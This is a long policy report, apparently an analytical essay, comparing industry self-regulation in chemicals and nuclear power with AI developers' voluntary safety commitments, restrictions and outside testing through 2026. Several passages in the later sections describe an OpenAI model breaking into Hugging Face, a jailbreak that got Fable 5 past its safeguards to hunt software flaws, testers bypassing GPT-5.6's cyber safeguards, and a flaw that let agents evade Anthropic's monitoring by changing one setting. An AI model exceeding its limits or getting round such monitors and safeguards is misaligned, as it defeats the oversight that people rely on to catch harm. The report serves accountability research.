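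King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left Responsible Care, to account for hidden differences between companies. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant, but few companies changed status after 1990, so this test had little data. It supports the conclusion that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but doesn't establish that the program slowed it.

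In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question with a better measure of plant size, each plant's yearly employee count. King and Lenox had estimated plant size in earlier years partly from production ratios that companies reported to the government. These ratios were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

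They also looked for something that would push a company to join but would not itself change pollution at the plant they were studying. They mainly used conditions at the company's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Any difference at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to be due to membership. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a company's plants, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could test only indirectly whether it does.

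Their final estimates, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, were worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, enough to cancel almost four years of the industry's average improvement. The size of this increase is somewhat uncertain, because the main estimate in the working paper, which used a smaller sample, was a small increase that could have been due to chance. Neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

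The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, count the result among those in which self-regulation improved members' performance. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a company may act on advice about preventing explosions even if nobody forces it to. It has less reason to spend money cutting routine emissions that mostly affect other people.

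Responsible Care may also have helped the industry's reputation, as its founders intended. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies rose after a major crisis and fell once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association could protect a shared reputation by improving public perception without reducing pollution. A fishing community doesn't have that option, because overfishing depletes the fish whatever the public thinks.

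### What outside audits changed

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor instead of assessing itself. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at member plants before and after the change with those at other chemical plants over the same years. It found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

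The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not whether its emissions were low or falling. A company that polluted heavily could therefore be certified if it had such a system.

Audits of management systems have a better record elsewhere. Under ISO 14001, an international standard launched in 1996, a company reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan and makes named people responsible for it. Most of the certificate's value comes from an outside audit, which the company must repeat every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

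Companies pay for certification partly for the reputation it brings. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, interviewed managers at three certified plants, one of which flew an ISO 14001 flag. Only one manager thought certification sent a message to consumers. But all nine government regulators they spoke to saw certification as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard" of its kind.

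Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 held the certificate by the end of 2001. Certified facilities were in breach of the law 11.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the others, a difference of about four days a year. After correcting for selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time in breach by about 25 days a year.

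Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the correction, which works in two steps. A statistical model first predicts which facilities will seek certification, using their past violations, inspections, size and surroundings. The estimate of legal compliance then adjusts for unobserved traits that affect both certification and compliance. Facilities with a middling compliance record were the most likely to join, while those that were always or never in breach were the least likely. The model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its legal compliance only by changing its likelihood of seeking certification. This is a strong assumption, though Potoski and Prakash got similar results from several other specifications.

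Even taken at face value, the result shows that a voluntary management system helped certified companies break fewer existing laws, not that it led them to exceed what those laws required. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski report that certified companies also pollute less on average. They had cautioned in the earlier article that certification might not work if mandatory rules were weaker.

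Audited management systems helped under ISO 14001 but made no visible difference in Responsible Care, possibly because facilities sought ISO 14001 certification by choice, whereas chemical companies had to accept audits to stay in their trade association. Another possible reason is that the studies measured different things. Companies often break environmental rules out of ignorance or disorganisation, and a management system can fix both. Cutting emissions further usually means buying equipment, which a management system doesn't pay for.

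### The nuclear exception

People who believe that an industry can police itself usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams to inspect and grade its members' plants against standards stricter than the legal minimum. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

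King and Lenox draw on the work of the scholar Joseph Rees to contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had fewer member companies, so each had more to lose from another's mistake. Federal law reinforced this by making every reactor operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's own insurance. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that spent heavily on safety was in little danger of losing customers to a cheaper rival.

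The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reinforced peer pressure, because it can close a reactor. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked having a reactor closed, as well as embarrassment at the next meeting of chief executives.

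It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a programme at once, which removes selection bias but leaves no non-members for comparison. Three Mile Island also frightened the regulator, the insurers and the utilities themselves, and any of them might have made reactors safer without INPO.

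### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

Visible enforcement of a minimum standard is the best-supported condition for over-compliance. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now partly meet this condition for frontier developers. California's maximum penalty is low, but the evidence from paper mills suggests that the amount may matter less than whether the state ever imposes it. Small fines on a few mills changed the behaviour of many others, though the mills may also have feared harsher punishment for a repeat offence. An early case against one AI developer could have a similar effect on the rest, though regulators would probably need to bring further cases.

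A mill must also keep its pollution below a numerical limit in its permit, which it can't rewrite as a developer can rewrite its safety framework. Researchers used emissions records to discover that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution, and AI has no counterpart to those records. Without them, the programme's members could have kept citing their codes of practice as proof of progress.

Voluntary programmes also seem to need someone outside the industry who can check members and punish those that fall behind. King and Lenox proposed this after comparing Responsible Care with INPO, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* says effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The White House pledge of September 2026 includes outside checks but no punishment. The chemical industry's experience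 suggests that the pledge's audits, and those that Illinois will require, will achieve little if auditors check only that a company has a framework and follows its procedures, without examining how dangerous its models are or whether its safeguards work.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that it has only a few companies, and one company's disaster could hurt them all. The financial incentives are less similar. No law in California, New York or the EU makes one developer pay for another's accident, as US federal law does for reactor operators. The utilities that accepted INPO's inspections also mostly didn't compete for each other's customers, whereas an AI developer that delays a model to meet a higher standard can lose business to one that doesn't.

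## Who rewards an AI developer for being seen as careful?

If caution costs a developer sales, it pays off only if someone outside the company makes up the loss. Customers could pay more, good researchers could accept its job offers, investors and insurers could give it better terms, and governments could offer contracts or lighter regulation. Two decisions Anthropic made in 2026 provide the best evidence so far of how some of these groups react when caution is expensive.

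### Customers

A choice experiment can measure how much buyers would pay for safety. Respondents choose between products that differ in price and features, such as a chatbot for $20 a month and one for $25 that outsiders have tested for safety. If half pick the more expensive one, the testing is worth about $5 a month to the typical respondent. Asking people whether they care about safety doesn't produce a figure like this, because they can say yes without accepting a higher price.

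Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a related experiment in seven countries, but they studied how citizens want governments to regulate AI, not what people would buy. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative on offer. A voter can want such a law and still use the cheapest chatbot, because one person's purchase hardly changes the chance of a disaster, while a law covers every developer. Polls like this suggest that politicians could gain by demanding caution, but they are weak evidence of whether customers will pay for it.

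Chatbot users often have more ordinary concerns. In the user survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT's users rated interface design as their strongest reason for adopting it, followed by speed and suitability for work. Claude's strength was technical tasks. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app store reviews, found that Claude had the lowest average rating of the apps covered, 3.19 stars against 3.86 for ChatGPT and 3.99 for Microsoft Copilot. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not earn it much goodwill in these reviews, though reviewers are not typical users and a low rating may reflect bugs or prices.

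Businesses can find safeguards a nuisance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers" and that many users found the safeguards too broad. Anthropic was defending itself against a government order, so it had a reason to stress its sacrifices. But the reported complaints are plausible, because these safeguards mostly protect people other than the customer. Anyone surveying business buyers would need to ask about them separately from the security of the buyers' own data.

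### Staff, investors and insurers

In June 2026, well-known researchers announced that they were leaving Google for OpenAI and Anthropic, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. This is weak evidence of a reward for caution, even in Anthropic's case, because OpenAI also gained from the departures and researchers also change jobs for money, computing power and colleagues. Better evidence would come from comparing how often people accept similar job offers from a company before and after it strengthens or abandons a safety promise.

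The fall in Alphabet's shares suggests that investors care about losing talent. If caution helps a company recruit, investors might reward it indirectly. But one fall is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. Economists usually account for this by subtracting the change they would expect from the wider market's movement. If a share falls 3 percent on a day when its usual relationship with the market implies a fall of 2 percent, the news can explain at most the remaining percentage point. Economists could not use this method to measure how investors reacted to Anthropic's decisions in the spring of 2026, because the company had no publicly traded shares. It was still meeting investors ahead of a stock market listing that July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

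Unlike the other audiences, insurers gain from a precaution only if it reduces claims. An insurer of frontier AI has few past disasters to show which precautions work, so it would have to rely on inspections, as the nuclear industry's insurer partly does, or on the same public documents as everyone else.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

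Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its ordinary subscribers and most of its business customers got no access.

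The restriction was over-compliance in a strict sense. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it, so SB 53 did not either.

Critics suspected that Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was an advertisement. A company that calls a model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors and customers how powerful it is. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent can verify them. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. The software developer Simon Willison, however, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

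Some outsiders did get to test Mythos. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range three to thirteen months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal because they used results for an early, weaker version of Mythos.

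The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

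Anthropic could have described a real danger accurately and still have announced it for the publicity. Of the four signs of a reputational motive, visibility and audience are present. Anthropic published a 244-page document about a model that hardly anyone could use, and the partners it chose included some of the largest potential buyers of AI. The timing is less suspicious, because Anthropic announced the restriction about six weeks after it began using the model internally, and no summit or vote explains the date.

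It is harder to judge whether the caution lapsed once attention faded. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, and kept a version without them for trusted organisations. A company that wanted to give defenders a head start and needed two months to build safeguards would do this, but so might one that had already gained publicity from its caution and now wanted sales.

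Before letting staff use an early version of the model widely, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Outsiders could not see this precaution at the time, so self-protection explains it better than reputation does. Self-protection may also explain part of the public restriction, since a wave of break-ins using a new Anthropic model would have invited lawsuits.

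In the signalling model, the restriction shows that a company is careful only if a careless company would lose more by imposing it. Two companies with the same AI model would give up similar sales by withholding it, so the difference would have to come from how much each feared the consequences of release. A company short of computing capacity could also lose little by withholding a model, whether or not it was careful. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal sales forecasts and capacity plans to rule that out.

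### When the government set the limits

On 12 June, days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for trusted organisations. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after working with the government on a system to block such attempts.

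Officials then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never made such a request. OpenAI agreed but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default," as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

| Model | Who chose the limit | Who had access | How long it lasted | Was it required? |
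|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected organisations, for cybersecurity | From 7 April; a public model of the same class followed on 9 June | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, by order | Nobody, once Anthropic had switched it off | 12 June to 1 July | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | US government, by request | A small group of trusted partners | 26 June to 9 July | Formally no |

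OpenAI technically did more than the law required, because the government requested the delay but did not order it. But the government had just used an order against OpenAI's closest rival, so OpenAI could expect one if it refused. Its delay therefore shouldn't count as evidence that reputation makes companies careful. The delay may still have made the model safer. The AI Security Institute found ways to bypass GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours during testing, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release.

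These events are also poor evidence that governments treat a careful company more gently. Anthropic had held back a model over this risk and had let American and British officials test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it still lost its new flagship product for almost three weeks. Officials seem to have reacted to the models' capabilities and to a specific weakness. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that they intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic's decision in April may have helped to establish that models this strong need special handling. If so, it raised costs for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

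### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's other expensive decision was to keep limits on how customers could use a model it was already selling. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic's limits went beyond the minimum requirement because they ruled out uses that the law allows.

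The next day Anthropic lost its contract, and OpenAI announced a replacement deal worth up to $200 million. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk," a label intended for products that could expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors, and the company's executives said the total loss could reach billions of dollars, OODA Loop reported. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon would not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency.

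The courts have split over the Pentagon's response. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked it in March and ruled against the Pentagon in August. A separate designation under another law remained, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

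Consumers reacted within days. By Saturday, 28 February, Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the company, more than a million people a day signed up in the following week, and that Claude led Apple's AI app rankings in more than 20 countries. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 percent that Saturday, according to figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* cites data showing that people uninstalled ChatGPT 295 percent more often than usual.

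Claude was already climbing the American App Store before the surge, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes as a sign that Anthropic's mission and market may be aligned. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*, Claude ranked 131st at the end of January, spent much of February in the top 20 and had reached sixth by the middle of the week in which Anthropic refused. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* attributes the start of a long stay in the top ten to Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which mocked OpenAI for bringing advertising to ChatGPT.

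The adverts can't easily explain why so many people deleted ChatGPT three weeks later, so the dispute very probably caused part of the final jump. People's reasons for switching are less clear. Some may have wanted a more careful developer, while others may have disliked the Trump administration, opposed surveillance or been angry with OpenAI. They could all switch without paying, because Claude has a free version. Anthropic's paid subscriptions more than doubled in the first months of 2026, a company spokesperson said in Tech Digest, but that period includes the weeks before the dispute. The most useful figure would be the share of that week's new users who were still paying a year later.

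At $20 a month, about 830,000 people would need to subscribe for a year to bring in $200 million. That number is conceivable for a company signing up a million people a day, most of them presumably on free plans. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million subscribers.

The backlash also affected OpenAI's behaviour, or at least its publicity. The company later published additional contract language barring its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and from unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. The weapons clause mostly repeats existing rules. OpenAI kept the contract without clearly accepting a limit as strict as Anthropic's.

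Anthropic's refusal did not end criticism of its military work. Press reports cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) said American forces had used Claude in their raid in Venezuela. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best safety grade of any company but singled it out for "questionable military engagements." They pointed to a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, recounts that Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. Amodei added that even if it had been used in the strike, this would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic's limits rule out weapons that act alone but allow Claude to help people choose targets.

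The four signs of a reputational motive are less useful here than they were for Mythos. The refusal was highly visible, partly because of Hegseth's ultimatum, and his deadline set the timing. Every possible audience was watching at once. There has also been no chance to see whether Anthropic would keep to its limits in private, because the lawsuits have kept those limits in the news.

When Anthropic refused, it knew that it could lose the contract and that the Pentagon might blacklist it, but it had no way of knowing that Claude would reach the top of the App Store two days later. A company interested only in its image with consumers would have been taking a large and poorly defined risk, so sincere conviction is a more likely explanation here than it is for most public promises. Concern about staff is another possible explanation, because after the 2018 protests at Google, Anthropic's managers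 had reason to fear resignations if they gave way.

In March, Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message in which he had criticised the Trump administration. Because he did not write the message for the public, it suggests that his opposition was not just a performance for customers. But he wrote it to employees, who could also reward him for standing firm.

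## Did companies keep their red-teaming and other White House pledges?

Anthropic acted alone when it held back Mythos and when it refused the Pentagon, so neither decision shows how developers usually behave. The White House commitments of 2023 allow a broader comparison, because sixteen companies made much the same promises. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

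The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

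The first commitment is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems." The White House text commits companies to using independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope." Where relevant, the tests should cover weapons, hacking, a model's ability to use tools and copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The text doesn't specify how many experts a company needs or how much time they should have for testing.

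The July 2023 version of the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind its rivals could release a model that the pledges didn't cover. The September version covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

Companies intended the promises to last only until regulation covered the same issues, but it is unclear from the text whether a state or European law would count. A company could therefore argue in 2026 that California's SB 53 has replaced its promise to publish safety reports.

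### What sixteen companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company using only documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

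The average score was about 53 percent (the published abstract gives 52). OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average score for each commitment and how many of the sixteen companies met its easiest and hardest indicators.

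| Commitment | Average score | Most companies met | Fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Testing by outsiders: 8 | Testing for all the listed risks: 2 |
| Sharing information | 53% | Belonging to a forum: 16 | Sharing non-public information with government: 2 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Security measures for weights: 4 | Programme to detect insider threats: 1 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme: 7 | New bounties, contests or prizes: 4 |
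| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Labels for images: 15 | Labels for audio: 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities: 16 | Results of adversarial testing: 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | AI safety research: 12 | Empowered trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | Support for research: 9 | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |

The figures for weight security depend on the score given to Palantir, a data analysis company. The paper's abstract includes it among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 percent. The detailed results give it full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent. The table above uses the abstract's figures.

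The score for labelling is high partly because eight companies did not make audio or image models and so passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent. Without the automatic passes, the sixteen companies would have earned about half of all the points available to them.

The study's score for rewarding reports of flaws is probably too low. Companies could meet the pledge by either setting up new bounties or adding AI to an existing bounty scheme, but the study counts these as two separate indicators. Google therefore got only half marks for adding AI to its existing scheme, although that was enough to meet the pledge. Eight of the sixteen companies did at least one of the two and so kept the pledge as written.

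On external red-teaming, for example, the researchers passed Anthropic because it had worked with outside biosecurity experts and joined a public event called the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Cohere, a Canadian developer, passed solely because it joined that event. IBM had hired another company to test its Granite models but failed because it published no details of how the testing worked. Apple also failed because it described red-teaming projects with outside participants but not a detailed programme. Amazon scored zero for lack of evidence, although the researchers' notes on another indicator record that it reported using external red-teaming.

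The scores therefore measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Red-teaming is a partial exception. The signers also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports, so a company that publishes nothing about red-teaming a model covered by the pledge has broken that promise.

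The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41. The early signers included the largest frontier developers, which probably did more safety work already, and some later signers hardly developed models at all, so these gaps don't show that signing early or joining the forum made a company more careful. The study also doesn't compare signers with companies that never signed, so it can't show how much of the signers' safety work the pledge caused.

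### Keeping the letter of a promise

Companies could earn some points by doing very little. All sixteen met the indicator for joining a forum to share safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information about their models. Cohere met the indicator for reporting its model's limitations by listing the languages the model supported.

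Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more favourably than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its pledge to share information by publishing material about its models, but its pledge to report publicly already required this. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered AI.

Safety reports can also follow the expected form while leaving out what a reader would need to check them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a list of reporting criteria. Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stated a concrete result that would have disproved the company's conclusion. A developer may have good reason to keep questions about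 weapons secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the last omission, which a company could easily fix if it had decided in advance what result would change its mind.

### How much outside testers get to see

Internal red-teamers are company employees. They may test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to find out what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. Outside testers try similar things, but usually through an API, an online connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers.

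*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. With grey-box access, testers can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets them examine the whole model and retrain it. Most testers get black-box access, limited technical information, and days rather than weeks for testing. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

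Short tests can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. If a model gives usable help with an attack once in every 200 attempts, a tester who has time for 100 attempts has a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1 percent. More time also lets testers correct their own mistakes and follow up odd results. Longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and sometimes delays the release.

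Testing also takes more work now. Many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and asked it questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A model that works for hours with access to other software can go wrong in many more ways, and a tester has to set up a realistic task to find them.

Companies still run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped test. A tester that depends on a developer for money or future access has a reason to avoid offending it.

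Developers' current safety frameworks promise less outside testing than the 2023 pledge, which called for independent experts to test every major release within its scope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside testing "as appropriate," and OpenAI "when available and feasible." Each company can therefore decide when outside testing is worthwhile, though the companies do more of it now than in 2023.

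### What companies changed afterwards

The pledge did not require companies to fix the problems testers found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether companies did so anyway. The study collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

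Of the 211 hazards, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only 25 of those, or 14 percent. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly connected to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case involved binding action.

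This is a minimum estimate of how often companies act, because a company that fixes a problem without crediting the tester counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57 percent. Companies may keep quiet because describing a fix can help attackers look for a way around it. But a company that wants a reputation for safety has a strong reason to announce its fixes. The low rate therefore suggests either that many problems went unfixed or that companies saw little benefit in admitting that someone else had found them.

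Companies have clearly responded to outside scrutiny in some cases. OpenAI, for example, reportedly repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result. That revision would be an effect of outside scrutiny, but it would change the company's argument rather than the model or its safeguards.

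### Testing that the pledge never asked for

Outside testing became more regular after 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's evaluation team has been growing since November 2023. Scale AI reports that several developers in the United States have agreements to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, access to models before release. Among other evaluations, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships on GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Leading developers now routinely bring in outsiders to test important new models, which by itself is little more than the 2023 pledge required.

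Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went beyond the red-teaming pledge by letting outsiders examine models and systems that they used only in-house. The pledge calls for independent experts to test public releases, but a model can do damage before its release, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. In February and March 2026, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

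In March 2026, a METR employee also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws this uncovered. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it if someone changed a single setting. METR thought that a tester without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed the flaw.

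After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research visit its offices, and agreed to extend the visit from two days to six when they needed more information. They still could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time, so this visit is weaker evidence of voluntary caution than Anthropic's decision to invite a tester in March.

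In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators a permanent place at Anthropic, and Sam Altman then promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic had already signed the September White House pledge, which called for an outside auditor or evaluator. Employee-like access and publication without a veto go beyond the pledge's requirement.

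Giving evaluators this much freedom is a stronger signal of care than publishing a policy, but a company can weaken the signal by controlling the terms. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers can judge how much the removals matter only if METR discloses, as it did in its spring report, whether the removed material affected its conclusions.

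Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they examine are another concern. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so an outsider would want to know how much it earns from projects that use Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled rules yet for how evaluators are funded or what they may see and report.

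All of this still depends on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies," as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) puts it. A developer that gives evaluators access risks embarrassment and lawsuits over what they find, while a rival that refuses access avoids those risks.

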